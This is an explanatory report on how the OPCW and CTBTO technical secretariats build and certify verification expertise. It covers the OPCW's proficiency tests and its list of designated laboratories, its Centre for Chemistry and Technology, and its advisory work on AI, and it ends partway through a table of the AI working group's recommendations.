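# The OPCW and CTBTO technical secretariats as models of expertise in a treaty body

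## Two treaty secretariats and the kinds of expertise they need

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna check whether states comply with two arms control treaties. The OPCW works under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans making, holding and using chemical weapons. The CTBTO works under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions, whether or not they are weapon tests. Member states govern each body, which employs a permanent expert staff called the technical secretariat. The staff mainly work on verification, which means gathering and assessing evidence of whether states comply. People who propose new international institutions often cite these two as proof that such an institution can have first-rate technical expertise.

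### The two treaties and their members

The Chemical Weapons Convention has been in force since 29 April 1997 and has 193 member states. The encyclopedia entry *Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons* lists only four UN members outside the convention: Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan.

The test-ban treaty has almost as many adherents as the Chemical Weapons Convention, but it has not entered into force. The UN General Assembly adopted it on 10 September 1996, and it opened for signature two weeks later. Tonga's ratification on 7 July 2026 brought the totals to 188 signatories and 179 ratifications, according to CTBTO's *Tonga ratifies CTBT, completing Treaty universalisation in Pacific region* (2026). The treaty will take effect 180 days after 44 named states have all ratified it, regardless of how many others have. These 44 states took part in the 1996 negotiations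 and had nuclear power or research reactors at the time.

The test ban treaty cannot enter into force without all 44 required ratifications, and nine are missing. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) lists the nine states. The United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed but not ratified, India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed, and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023.

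### Why the Vienna secretariat is provisional

The body that operates in Vienna as the CTBTO is a Preparatory Commission, because the organization that the test-ban treaty describes does not exist yet. The signatory states created the commission on 19 November 1996 through CTBTO's *Resolution Establishing the Preparatory Commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization* (1996). Its staff is the Provisional Technical Secretariat, which opened on 17 March 1997.

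The signatories needed to start early because the treaty requires a working verification system on the day it enters into force, and nobody can install a worldwide network of sensors in 180 days. The resolution therefore required the Commission to build the system, test it and run it provisionally. The Commission is to hand everything over at the first conference of the treaty's parties and then dissolve. The resolution sets no date for that conference because it depends on the 44 ratifications. The Commission was meant to be temporary, but by November 2026 it had existed for thirty years.

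A state only has to sign the treaty to become a member of the Commission. The United States, China and Russia are therefore members, and all three owe annual dues on a scale adapted from the UN's. A signatory that has not paid in full within 365 days of the bill loses its vote, unless the Commission accepts that the cause was beyond its control. According to CTBTO's *The Preparatory Commission*, about 80 per cent of the budget goes to verification.

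While its status is provisional, the CTBTO secretariat cannot send inspectors to the site of a suspected test, because the treaty allows such inspections only after entry into force. Until then, according to the arms control scholar Trevor Findlay, any judgement that a state has broken the treaty can only be political, not legally binding. In *The Role of International Organizations in WMD Compliance and Enforcement*, Findlay (2020) also notes an odd advantage of the CTBTO's global sensors, which detect explosions in every country, including those that never signed. The OPCW, whose treaty is fully in force, verifies only its own members' conduct. It did not verify allegations of chemical attacks in Syria until Syria joined in 2013, though it supported a separate UN mission there earlier that year.

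### Who governs the secretariats

*Article VIII The Organization* of the Chemical Weapons Convention divides the OPCW into three organs, a plan that the drafters of the test-ban treaty copied closely. The Conference of all member states, which have one vote each, meets every year and is formally the highest organ. It elects an Executive Council, which supervises daily business. The technical secretariat carries out verification under a Director-General, whom the Conference appoints for a four-year term, renewable once.

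Findlay judges that the Council holds the power in practice, because it deals with budgets and accusations. The OPCW's Council has 41 members serving two-year terms. Each region has a quota of seats, some of which go, as a rule, to its states with the largest chemical industries. The test-ban treaty provides for a Council of 51, which will be formed only when the treaty enters into force. For now, the full meeting of signatories governs in Vienna, with one working group for money and administration and another for verification.

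These are political bodies, and states compete for seats on them. In November 2026 Russia lost its bid for one of the OPCW Council's Eastern European seats to Estonia and Poland. Russia's representative complained afterwards that states with shared military and political interests would hold more than a third of the Council, the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *俄常驻代表：禁止化学武器组织执行理事会中超三分之一的席位由拥有共同军事利益的国家占据* (2026). That share matters because the Council decides questions of substance by two-thirds of all its members, or 28 votes, so any 14 states acting together can block a decision.

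Both treaties have rules meant to keep this politics away from the staff. Officials may not seek or take instructions from any government, and governments promise not to try to influence them. The hiring rules put quality first but add other conditions. The chemical convention calls for the highest standards of "efficiency, competence and integrity", and the test-ban treaty adds professional expertise and experience. Under both treaties, recruitment must also draw on as wide a geographical range as possible, the staff must stay as small as the work allows, and only citizens of member states may serve. An Indian or Pakistani seismologist, however good, cannot work for the secretariat in Vienna, because neither country has signed the test-ban treaty.

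### Three tasks that go by the name of expertise

Calling a treaty body "expert" can refer to any of three tasks. The first is making measurements, such as finding a nerve agent in a soil sample or determining the time and place of a tremor. The second is judging other people's measurements, for instance deciding whether a national laboratory is good enough for its results to count. The third is deciding whether a state broke the treaty, which draws on measurements but also involves law and, since states make the decision, political interest.

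Both secretariats are allowed to take their own measurements and to judge those made by others. OPCW inspectors collect samples, and the organization runs its own laboratory and tests national laboratories before letting them analyse real samples. The CTBTO secretariat processes data from its sensor network, checks how well the network performs, and certifies the stations and laboratories in it.

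Neither secretariat may decide that a state has broken its treaty. At the OPCW, Article VIII gives that power to the Executive Council and the Conference. The Council consults the state concerned and can ask it to correct the problem by a deadline. If that fails, the Council can inform the other members, take the case to the Conference or recommend measures. In grave and urgent cases, it must go directly to the UN General Assembly and Security Council. The secretariat could inform the Council's recent decision on Syria, but had no vote on it. The Council restored Syria's rights and privileges in the organization by consensus on 9 July 2026, according to *OPCW restores Syria's rights and privileges with broad international support* (Eyon, 2026), a report for the Syrian state news agency.

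The line between finding facts and passing judgement is less clear in practice than in the treaty. In 2018 the OPCW's Conference gave the secretariat power to identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria, a step that Findlay calls controversial. Naming a perpetrator is formally a finding of fact, but if the perpetrator is a government's own air force, the Council has little left to decide except the consequences. Officials also exercise discretion earlier, when they choose which suspicious results deserve the governing body's attention. Findlay thinks a secretariat's influence is greatest and most exposed at this point.

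The CTBTO secretariat in Vienna has less authority than the OPCW's. The test-ban treaty's protocol leaves the final judgement on the nature of any event to the member states, so the secretariat does not formally rule even on whether a tremor was a nuclear explosion, whereas an OPCW laboratory can name the chemical it found. The two treaties also differ on who may raise concerns about compliance. The OPCW secretariat must tell its Council of any doubts about compliance that arose in its verification work and that it could not resolve with the state concerned. The parallel clause in CTBTO's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (2022), the printed edition of the treaty, requires the secretariat to report unresolved problems in doing its job but does not mention doubts about compliance. The CTBTO's Council takes up concerns that a member state raises.

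A statement from February 2026 shows this restraint. When journalists asked about a disputed event in western China on 22 June 2020, the secretariat's head, Robert Floyd, replied that the network had detected two very small seismic events 12 seconds apart, and gave the coordinates of each. The network can currently identify explosions with a yield (the energy released) of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and these events were far below that. CTBTO (2026) concluded that nobody could assess the cause with confidence from these data alone.

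The CTBTO secretariat's restraint is not total. Its head has publicly criticized nuclear tests that the monitoring network detected, including those of North Korea, which has not signed the treaty. But North Korea had announced those tests itself, so the criticism did not require the secretariat to settle a disputed fact.

### Owned, borrowed and certified expertise

A secretariat with a small staff cannot do all its measuring alone. It can get the skill it needs in three ways, labelled here as *owned*, *borrowed* and *certified* because the literature has no standard names for them.

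Owned expertise comes from the treaty body's own staff and instruments. The clearest example is the International Data Centre in Vienna, where secretariat staff process sensor recordings and send data and bulletins to member states. The test-ban treaty makes the centre an integral part of the secretariat, so no single government can withdraw it.

Borrowed expertise is skill that member states lend. The CTBTO relies on it to run the sensors of the International Monitoring System, a network planned to have 321 stations. The treaty puts the network under the secretariat's authority, but the state that hosts or takes responsibility for each station owns and operates it. The organization pays most of the running costs of the main stations, but it does not employ the people who run them and could lose their skill if a host state stopped cooperating.

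Certified expertise is outside skill that the body tests and approves. The best-known example is the OPCW's designated laboratories. These national laboratories have shown in graded exercises that they can identify chemicals without being told what a sample contains. The secretariat needs staff who can tell good chemistry from bad. This is a different skill from being a world-class chemist and takes fewer resources, but people with no laboratory experience probably could not keep it up for long.

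The categories overlap in practice. A monitoring station, for example, belongs to its host state but must be certified before it counts as part of the network. The labels help show what each kind of expertise depends on. Owned skill suffers first if a budget shrinks, borrowed skill is the most exposed to a dispute with a host government, and certified skill lasts only as long as someone outside finds it worthwhile to keep passing the test.

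### Niches, and what "world-class" might mean

Each body has what can be called a niche, rather than trying to know everything about the weapons it deals with: a narrow, measurable task that one international body is better placed than others to perform for all member states. Determining whether a particular chemical is present in a sample fits this definition, because the task is narrow and a test with known samples can show how often a laboratory gets it right. The definition excludes judging whether a government intends to rebuild its arsenal, which is neither narrow nor measurable and which an intelligence agency is better placed to attempt. It also excludes work that serves only the countries able to pay for it. The test-ban treaty is unusually firm on this last point, giving every party, however poor or small, an equal right to verification and access to all the data, raw as well as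 processed.

A secretariat can be better placed than others without being the best. Praise for the OPCW and CTBTO secretariats tends to treat three claims as one, although each needs different evidence.

A treaty body might be world-class because its instruments are the *most sensitive*, able to detect a smaller explosion or a fainter trace than anyone else's. Testing this requires comparing them with rival systems, and the strongest rivals are national ones, about which governments disclose little. The test-ban treaty expressly lets states keep using their own monitoring alongside the international network, and a government that has concentrated its sensors around one foreign test site may well detect more there than the CTBTO does.

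It might instead be the most trusted. States that distrust one another's intelligence may accept a finding from a staff that answers to all of them, especially if they can check the raw data themselves. Very sensitive instruments help, but when one party to a dispute controls them, their results persuade few on the other side. The most relevant evidence comes from disputes, especially from how a state behaves when a finding goes against it.

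The CTBTO secretariat might also be the only one of its kind, since no other organization runs a test-ban monitoring network on behalf of nearly every government. That makes it hard to replace and gives it real influence, but it isn't evidence of quality, because a mediocre service could also have no competitors.

Findlay calls the capabilities of both the OPCW and the CTBTO impressive. But he says the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civil nuclear programmes, has the largest staff and the most sophisticated verification system of the three standing organizations that verify treaties on weapons of mass destruction. The reputation of the OPCW and the CTBTO, if deserved, rests on their doing a few things well.

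### An old argument about inspectors

Concern about whether a verifier can stay competent predates both treaties. In 1946 the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, a US government plan for the international control of atomic energy, argued that an inspectorate without its own research would fall behind the people it was inspecting. The two later treaties list their secretariats' functions at length but do not include research. The chemical convention asks the OPCW only to consider how to use advances in science and technology, and the test-ban treaty asks its parties to cooperate in examining new monitoring methods.

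The OPCW and CTBTO secretariats are therefore a later test of what a verifier needs. How did they acquire their expertise with small staffs and no research mandate? In which of the three senses is that expertise world-class, and does it hold up when a state disputes a result? Does AI include any task narrow and measurable enough for an international body to develop similar expertise?

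## How the OPCW tests and designates outside laboratories

The OPCW's *Scope of Activities of Designated Laboratories*, a 1997 decision by the member states, allows only designated laboratories to analyse authentic samples, meaning real ones collected by the OPCW. A laboratory earns this status mainly by passing proficiency tests, in which it must identify chemicals the organizers have hidden in soil, water or other material.

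### From trial comparisons to a standing network

Around 1990, while governments were still negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention, which would create the OPCW, a research project at the University of Helsinki ran trials in which laboratories in several countries analysed the same prepared samples to compare their skill. The project later became the Finnish Institute for Verification of the Chemical Weapons Convention (VERIFIN), which is now a designated laboratory. Official tests began in 1996, the year before the convention took effect.

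At their first conference, in May 1997, less than four weeks after the convention entered into force, the member states settled the main rules for running the tests, grading them and designating laboratories. A 1998 note shows that the OPCW already required accreditation and either three A's or two A's and a B, as it does today. In June 2000 the Executive Council added guidelines for laboratories whose performance declines after they qualify. A designated laboratory must take part in the testing programme every year, and it can face suspension or lose its status.

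The network has grown slowly under these rules. The OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Samples* (2000) listed 13 laboratories. Its *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2023) listed 26 laboratories in 21 states that September. The March 2026 document of the same title lists 29 laboratories, four of them suspended, in 24 states, or about one member state in eight.

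### One test from start to finish

The OPCW runs two of these tests a year, one starting in spring and one in autumn. Member states nominate the laboratories. For the 58th test, which ran from October 2025 to March 2026, the OPCW (2025) accepted nominations until 26 September. The OPCW (2026) reported that 25 states nominated 32 laboratories. Of these laboratories, 25 took the test for a grade, five took it as unscored trial participants and two helped to run it.

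Two designated laboratories volunteer to help with each test. One prepares the samples and the other evaluates the answers. The OPCW's own laboratory organizes the test under an accreditation from the Dutch national accreditation body. In the 58th test, a laboratory of South Korea's Agency for Defense Development prepared the samples and Spain's LAVEMA laboratory evaluated the answers. Both received an A for this work.

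Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory at Porton Down spent months preparing the 56th test and had to invent a realistic scenario of a suspected chemical release, according to WiredGov's *A quarter century of chemical weapons prevention*. *OPCW Proficiency Test* (Konopski, Liu and colleagues, 2014) describes the usual package as three samples, for example soil, water and an extract from a wipe. Together they contain four to nine "spiking chemicals", which the laboratories must find, at concentrations of at least 1 to 10 parts per million. The preparers may also add harmless material that interferes with the analysis. A test in 2000 had fuel oil in the soil and polyethylene glycol, a common industrial polymer, in the water. In 2020, during the pandemic, the package included hand sanitizer, according to Forensic Magazine's *National Lab to Complete Real-world Proficiency Tests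 for Chemical Weapons*.

The seven chemicals added to the samples in the 58th test were substances connected with weapons rather than weapons themselves, such as thiodiglycol, which forms when mustard gas reacts with water. Chemical agents break down in the open, so a laboratory that could recognize only the agent itself would often find nothing.

Each sample comes with a blank, which is the same soil or water without the added chemicals. A substance found in both was part of the background. Slides that AFAD, Turkey's disaster management agency, put online in 2026 describe two further checks. The first is a control, which contains chemicals added by the OPCW. The OPCW sends controls with authentic samples to see whether the laboratory finds those chemicals. The second is a "method blank", which the laboratory makes itself and prepares in the same way as the samples to reveal any contamination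 from its own glassware or solvents.

A laboratory must deliver its report within 15 calendar days of receiving the samples. It does not know which chemicals to look for or how many there are, and the convention covers whole families of compounds with a vast number of possible members. The main instrument is usually a gas chromatograph joined to a mass spectrometer. The chromatograph separates a mixture by sending it through a long, thin tube, where different substances travel at different speeds. The mass spectrometer then breaks up the molecules of each substance and sorts the fragments by mass, producing a pattern that chemists can compare with known ones. Two related compounds can produce nearly the same pattern, so an identification counts only if at least two different techniques give consistent results.

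The laboratory must also prove its findings in its report. According to Konopski and colleagues, the report has to give each chemical's name and structure, explain how the laboratory prepared the sample, and include the spectra and the comparisons with reference data. It does not have to state how much of each chemical was present. In the 58th test, a Hungarian military laboratory reported all seven chemicals, but the evaluators judged its data insufficient for every one, and it received a D.

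The evaluating laboratory then drafts an assessment, which the OPCW's staff discuss with the participants at a meeting. The participants have two weeks to comment and say whether they accept their grades. Afterwards the OPCW publishes every laboratory's name, its grade and the chemicals it missed. Any laboratory that made an error has to explain the cause and the remedy in writing before it may enter the next test.

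The table gives the grades for two recent tests, counting only the laboratories that took them for a grade. The figures for the 57th test come from the OPCW (2025).

| Grade | Result | 57th test (2025) | 58th test (2025–26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Identified every chemical | 2 | 12 |
| B | Identified all but one | 2 | 8 |
| C | Identified more than it missed | 8 | 3 |
| D | Identified fewer than half | 3 | 2 |
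| F | Reported a false positive | 1 | 0 |
| F* | Sent its report late | 1 | 0 |

The two columns differ partly because most of the strongest laboratories skipped the 57th test, but the tests also vary in difficulty. In the 56th test, getting an A depended on finding one compound, N,N-diisopropylethanimidamide. All seven graded laboratories that found it earned an A, and the 16 others that sent in a report missed it (OPCW, 2025). Laboratories in Belgium, Germany, South Korea and Spain missed an A only because they did not find this compound.

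The grades seem to reflect lasting skill more than luck. In the 58th test, all 11 graded laboratories that were designated and had no recent failures got an A, but only one of the 11 graded participants without a designation did.

### Why a false positive fails the test

A laboratory that misses one chemical drops a grade, but one that reports a relevant chemical that was not present gets an F, however many others it identified correctly. False reports are penalized more heavily because they could lead the OPCW to accuse an innocent state, which would then have good grounds for rejecting the OPCW's later findings as well. A missed chemical may let a violation go unnoticed, but another sample or laboratory might still reveal it. The penalty also discourages guessing, since a laboratory could otherwise improve its grade by listing every compound it half suspected.

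Evaluators neither reward nor punish a laboratory for reporting an impurity that came in with a spiking chemical. But false positives are a problem in practice. Participants reported seven in the 51st test, according to the OPCW (2022).

The rule gives laboratories a reason not to report a chemical that they have probably found but cannot quite prove is there. That seems the better error to encourage when the OPCW's findings can lead to accusations against governments.

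### Who passes: the list of March 2026

A laboratory must have accreditation from a recognized body, under the international standard for testing laboratories, before the OPCW can designate it. The OPCW's Director-General also considers whether the laboratory took part in at least three of the last five tests and whether its last three grades were three A's, or two A's and a B. The OPCW does not seem to apply the participation condition strictly. Türkiye's laboratory and several others had taken only two of the five tests before the March 2026 list. Only four laboratories were under suspension, far too few to account for all of these cases.

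The list does not identify the suspended laboratories, but it includes everyone's grades, and exactly four laboratories fall short.

| Laboratory | Last three grades, oldest first |
|---|---|
| Indian Institute of Chemical Technology | C, C, B |
| Chemical School, Japan Ground Self-Defense Force | C, C, B |
| CBRN defence research centre, Romania | D, C, B |
| CBRN Area Control Centre, Poland | A, A, C |

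A suspended laboratory keeps its designation but receives no authentic samples until its grades recover. The Indian, Japanese and Romanian laboratories each needed two more A's in a row. The Polish laboratory has a better record but will take longer to recover, because a C counts against a laboratory until three newer grades have replaced it. It found all seven chemicals in the 58th test but got no grade because it entered only as a trial participant.

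Sixteen of the A's in the list have a footnote. The OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2024) explains that in each case the laboratory did not take that test but received an A under a 2015 decision. That decision, the OPCW's *Additional Guidelines on the Designation of Laboratories* (2015), lets the secretariat grant an A for satisfactory analysis of authentic samples. The member states adopted it because compulsory tests were a "significant burden" on laboratories already busy with such samples. To qualify, a laboratory must identify the chemicals in the controls sent with the authentic samples, write a report that meets the standard of a proficiency test, and do at least as much work as a test would require.

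Because of this credit, and the A's given for helping to run tests, a laboratory can have three A's without having taken three tests. The designated laboratory of the Dutch research organization TNO earned its last two A's from authentic samples. Brazil's army laboratory earned one that way and another for evaluating the 56th test. Neither has taken a test as an ordinary participant since 2023. This probably does not weaken the check much, and may even strengthen it, because a laboratory knows months ahead when a proficiency test is coming and can put its best people on it, whereas the controls show how it performs on the job. However, outsiders can read the detailed results of a proficiency test but see only the A for authentic samples.

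The footnotes also show which laboratories have been analysing authentic samples, information the OPCW otherwise keeps confidential. The 12 laboratories with footnoted A's include ones in the United States, France, China and Iran, but neither of Russia's two. This is only weak evidence that the Russian laboratories have not analysed authentic samples, because a laboratory that has done so may still take the test and earn its A there.

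### Algeria's laboratory

The forensic institute of Algeria's National Gendarmerie received a D on an OPCW test in 2021. It took the next test as an unscored trial, then earned a B and two A's, which met the standard for designation. By August 2024 it was one of 30 designated laboratories, and the only one in Africa.

In the 56th test, the Algerian laboratory missed the same compound as 15 others and got a B. In the 57th, in 2025, it identified six of the seven spiking chemicals, which would have earned another B, but it received an F because it also reported a sulfonic acid that the evaluators classed as a false positive. Under the guidelines of 2000, a designated laboratory that reports a false positive loses its status, and the Algerian laboratory was no longer on the list in March 2026.

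Without the extra compound, the last three grades of Algeria's laboratory would have been an A and two B's, just short of the standard, and it would probably have been suspended. Poland's laboratory identified five chemicals in the same test, one fewer than Algeria's, and remains designated. Algeria's laboratory can regain its designation only by building up a new run of good grades, and it did not take part in the 58th test.

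Laboratories in Algeria, Japan, Poland and Türkiye joined or rejoined the OPCW's list of designated laboratories between September 2023 and August 2024. By March 2026, only Türkiye's of the four was still in good standing, which suggests that meeting the standard every year is harder than meeting it once.

### Blood, urine and toxins

A laboratory that can find a chemical in soil may not be able to find its traces in a victim's blood, where concentrations are usually far lower and the body has altered the substance. The member states therefore created a separate designation for biomedical samples, which come from people or animals. The rules are in the OPCW's *Designation of Laboratories for the Analysis of Authentic Biomedical Samples* (2015). The OPCW holds one biomedical test a year, and a designated laboratory needs two A's, or an A and a B, on its last two tests. A single C or D leads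 to suspension. A false positive ends the designation, as does a wrong answer on a control sent with authentic samples.

After the first biomedical test, 17 laboratories in 14 states qualified provisionally, according to the OPCW's *Status of the Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Biomedical Samples* (2016). None was in Africa or Latin America. The OPCW held the tenth test from February to August 2025 (OPCW, 2025). For the eleventh, it arranged for Britain's Porton Down laboratory to help prepare the samples and for a Chinese military medical academy to help evaluate the results (OPCW, 2025).

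The OPCW's tests for biotoxins, poisons made by living things, are still at the trial stage. Ricin, from castor beans, is a large protein, and the usual methods for small molecules do not work well on it. The OPCW held seven exercises and a first trial test on biotoxins between 2016 and 2024. In a second trial, on ricin, 21 of the 26 graded laboratories got an A and none reported a false positive, according to the OPCW (2026). The OPCW's own laboratory prepared the samples and evaluated the answers without outside help. Participation was voluntary, and the results did not count towards any designation. There is still no official biotoxin test after ten years of preparation, so the OPCW can add a new skill to its network, but only slowly.

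### Does the network favour rich states and their armies?

The list of designated laboratories is lopsided. It has had no African laboratory since Algeria dropped out, and Brazil's is the only one in Latin America. China, India, Russia, South Korea and the United States have two each. At least 19 of the 29 laboratories have names that refer to defence or the armed forces. A government facing an accusation might reasonably ask why military laboratories in other countries should judge the evidence.

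Money is clearly part of the explanation. The OPCW supplies test samples free of charge, but the laboratory or its government pays for everything else, including instruments that must be ready all year for work that may never come. The OPCW's *Designated Laboratories* page says that designation takes specialized infrastructure and long-term investment.

Yet wealth predicts the results poorly. Pakistan's laboratory earned three A's in a row, as did one of India's, while Japan's lost its good standing. In the 56th test, a Danish emergency management laboratory could not prove the presence of any chemical. A better predictor is a long-standing national programme to defend troops against chemical weapons, since such programmes already employ the chemists and have permission to handle the substances. This also explains the laboratories' military names. The OPCW therefore gets much of its expertise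 cheaply, from institutions that governments maintain for other reasons.

The OPCW replies that designation is open to any laboratory in any member state and that it helps those that want it. A newcomer usually begins with an easier exercise, the Chemical Analysis Competency Test. Under a twinning programme, an aspiring laboratory and a more experienced partner exchange staff for hands-on training. The OPCW also announced courses for 2026 in Finland, Spain, South Africa and India, and an online course about the tests. The South African and Indian hosts are themselves still trying to qualify, and each got a B in the 58th test. In October 2026 the organization invited African member states to apply for a research fellowship on biotoxin analysis, according to Sussex Harvard Information Bank's *OPCW institutional documents*, a catalogue of the OPCW's papers.

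There is some evidence that the newcomers are improving, though none that the OPCW's help caused it. Nigeria's food and drug agency proved one of eight chemicals in the 56th test, five of seven in the 57th and six of seven in the 58th. Kenya's government chemists proved three of seven in their trial. Tanzania's reported six but did not have sufficient data for any of them. Designation is open to African laboratories, as the OPCW says, but most African states are still far from achieving it.

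The best safeguard for the military laboratories' work is that laboratories from rival countries evaluate their results. The OPCW (2025) scheduled a Chinese laboratory to evaluate the spring 2026 test, using samples from Belgium, and an American one to evaluate the autumn test, using samples from Norway. This arrangement depends on goodwill, and as of October 2025 nobody had volunteered to supply the samples or evaluate the results for the April 2027 test. The mix of laboratories may also become more civilian over time. Customs and police laboratories and government chemists took part in the 58th test, although the newcomer closest to qualifying was a Slovak army unit, which had earned a C, a B and then an A.

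## What the OPCW's own laboratory and scientific advisers do

The OPCW has 29 designated laboratories to analyse its samples, but it also keeps its own laboratory near The Hague, mainly for neutrality. Somebody has to take custody of a sample from a suspected attack, choose the laboratories that will analyse it and check their work. A national laboratory could do this competently, but it might not convince a government that distrusts the country it belongs to.

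### Custody, checks and field instruments

The OPCW's laboratory processes and stores the samples that inspectors bring back from missions, organizes the proficiency tests, and assesses laboratories that want to join the network. Ian Anthony described these tasks in a 2024 paper for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

The convention's annex on verification requires at least two designated laboratories to analyse any sample that leaves the place of inspection. The OPCW's laboratory therefore divides the sample and sends out the portions with blanks and controls. If two laboratories in different countries find the same compound, the result is unlikely to come from a contaminated instrument or a dishonest chemist. Whoever prepares the vials cannot also analyse them, because they know which ones are controls.

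The in-house chemists thus leave to others the analysis that an accusation may be based on. They already know the contents of much of the material they analyse themselves, such as the controls or the ricin samples they prepared for the recent biotoxin trial.

Some samples never reach a laboratory, because the annex calls for inspectors to analyse them on site where possible, using approved instruments that they bring with them. The inspected state may watch the analysis and keep a share of each sample. At a chemical plant, the main instrument is usually a portable gas chromatograph-mass spectrometer. The OPCW keeps its field equipment in a store beside the laboratory, where inspectors also learn to use it.

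### The reference database

Inspectors compare their results with the OPCW Central Analytical Database, which holds the measured signatures of chemicals, such as their mass spectra. The member states set rules for the database at their first conference in May 1997, and the Executive Council approves new entries. Approval is slow, but it makes it harder for a government to complain later that inspectors matched its sample against a reference it had never accepted.

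The database follows the convention's schedules, the lists of chemicals that states must declare and control. Analysts cannot use it to identify a chemical that is not in it, and it gives them little information about where a substance came from. According to SIPRI, the OPCW was still discussing in 2024 whether to add such forensic information to the database or build a second one.

### From Rijswijk to the new centre

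The first laboratory opened in 1996 in a rented building in Rijswijk, just outside The Hague. At first it mainly supported the destruction of declared weapons and routine inspections of industry. Investigations of alleged attacks and training for member states later added to its work, but the building had no room to expand and had received no major upgrade since the OPCW moved in, according to the OPCW's *Centre for Chemistry and Technology*. In 2017 the secretariat began planning a replacement and asked member states for donations.

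Construction of the Centre for Chemistry and Technology began in June 2021, and the Dutch king opened it on 12 May 2023. It has 5,700 square metres of floor space and stands in Pijnacker-Nootdorp, 12 kilometres from headquarters (OPCW, 2023). The secretariat kept the Rijswijk laboratory running during the move so that it could still handle samples. In July 2023, the OPCW completed its largest original task when it confirmed that the last declared stockpiles had been destroyed. Chemistry World's *Chemical weapons watchdog opens new lab as end nears for deadly munitions* described the centre as equipment for what would follow, including more work on forensics and on industrial chemicals with military uses.

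The project had a budget of about €33.5 million, including €20.8 million for the building and €2.4 million for land. OPCW (2023) reported that the secretariat had spent €30.5 million by the end of May 2023 and planned to use spare money for improvements such as extra solar panels.

All of this money came from voluntary contributions. Fifty-seven countries contributed, but the amounts were very uneven. The European Union and its member states provided €16.2 million, almost half the cost, according to *Building Resilience Against Future Chemical Weapons Threats* (2023), a statement from the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS. Anthony calculated that the EU, its members, the United States, Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom together paid 95 per cent. China gave $30,000, less than the €35,000 from private individuals. Russia and Iran do not appear on the OPCW's list of donors.

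A government that dislikes a finding could therefore call the centre a Western laboratory, but the charge would be weak as long as the decisive analyses take place elsewhere, in a network that includes Chinese and Iranian laboratories. Dependence on a few donors is a more practical problem. The secretariat planned to start paying the running costs in 2024 from the regular budget, to which all members contribute. In 2023 these costs exceeded the estimate, mainly because inflation had raised the price of energy, cleaning, maintenance and security.

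### A research role without a research department

The convention gives the OPCW no research mandate, but the OPCW now says the centre will do research to improve its verification tools, alone or with partners. This brings the OPCW somewhat closer to the kind of inspectorate that the Acheson–Lilienthal Report recommended.

In the first months the centre mostly added training. Inspectors practised with toxic chemicals, instructors from East Africa took an online refresher course, and women chemists met for a symposium. AI has since become a regular subject. The secretariat and China held a four-day workshop in Shanghai in June 2025 for 39 people from 28 member states. In *Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Chemical Safety and Security Management* (2025), the OPCW promised a course on AI every year. In 2026 the OPCW devoted its annual workshop in Seoul to AI for the first time, according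 to Indian Chemical News' *AI reshapes future of chemistry as global experts gather in Seoul* (2026). China hosted another course in Hangzhou for nearly 50 trainees from 31 countries, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua.

The most developed research plan concerns chemical forensics, in which chemists work out how a substance was made as well as what it is. This can help to connect the substance with a suspect or to clear one. The laboratory's old job of storing samples is of limited help here, because a trial may begin years after an attack, when the stored agent has decayed. A court may then have to rely on the chemists' reports. Anthony concluded that investigators must write those reports to a standard that prosecutors can use and defence lawyers can challenge.

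He also thought the centre was poorly organized for such ambitions. In March 2024 it had a manager to run the building but no director to set a strategy. It was kept outside the secretariat's divisions so that none of them would take it over. The Director-General had no office for science and technology. Anthony recommended appointing a director and creating a science office, which would draft a programme of work and discuss it regularly with member states.

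The programme would also need steady funding, and Anthony considered three sources. The existing divisions could use the centre for their own projects, but then it would only carry out other people's plans. The regular budget could pay for a science office and longer appointments, but member states were not allowing the budget to grow. He preferred a new trust fund whose donors could not attach conditions. Donors had so far backed particular projects. The United States, for example, had agreed to support work on forensic methods and biotoxins, but existing staff had to do it, so the money did not add to the OPCW's overall capacity.

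Since then, there has been more evidence of activity than of reform. A working group on chemical forensics had met four times by April 2025 and expected to report in early 2026 (OPCW, 2025). Another group, on AI, held its September 2025 meeting at the centre (OPCW, *Summary of the Third Meeting*, 2025). In March 2026, the AI group listed the parts of the secretariat that would have to cooperate on a new data system, and the list did not include a science office. This suggests, but does not prove, that the OPCW had not created the science office Anthony wanted.

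Project money still came largely from individual donors. The EU and the United States helped to pay for the AI group, and the secretariat invited further contributions at the end of its report on the Shanghai workshop. At the annual conference in 2025, the UK government praised the centre as "tangible proof" of the legacy of Fernando Arias, the outgoing Director-General.

### The Scientific Advisory Board

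The secretariat has almost 500 staff, too few to follow every field that might affect chemical weapons. The convention therefore requires the Director-General to set up a Scientific Advisory Board, whose 25 independent experts come from member states but serve in a personal capacity. This resembles borrowed expertise, except that individuals, rather than governments, lend it. A trust fund pays for activities that the regular budget does not cover, and its donors may not restrict how the OPCW uses their money. Anthony modelled the centre on this arrangement.

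When a subject needs closer study, the Director-General can appoint a temporary working group that includes outside specialists. The group reports to the Board, and the Board advises the Director-General. The Director-General then sends the member states a written response, such as the one in OPCW (2025). Neither the Board, the Director-General nor the member states have to act on the advice. In 2019 a working group recommended hiring an adviser on chemical forensics, and in 2024 Anthony was still suggesting where such an adviser might be placed.

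The Board's record on AI shows the same gap between noticing and acting. It discussed growing chemical databases in 2012, covered AI and big data in a section of its 2018 report and held a workshop on AI in chemistry in 2022. On its recommendation, the Director-General then set up the working group on AI, which had 15 members from 14 states and worked throughout 2025. Yet the group found that secretariat staff were still typing in data from handwritten documents.

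### What the AI working group recommended

The group agreed on 16 recommendations, which the OPCW published in March 2026 in *Artificial Intelligence*. The table shows the main recommendations on the secretariat's own capacity.

| Subject | Advice | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| System for processing declarations | Build, or buy and adapt | Make states' declarations searchable and comparable |
| Secure chatbot | Build, or buy and adapt | Translate, summarize and give inspectors technical information |
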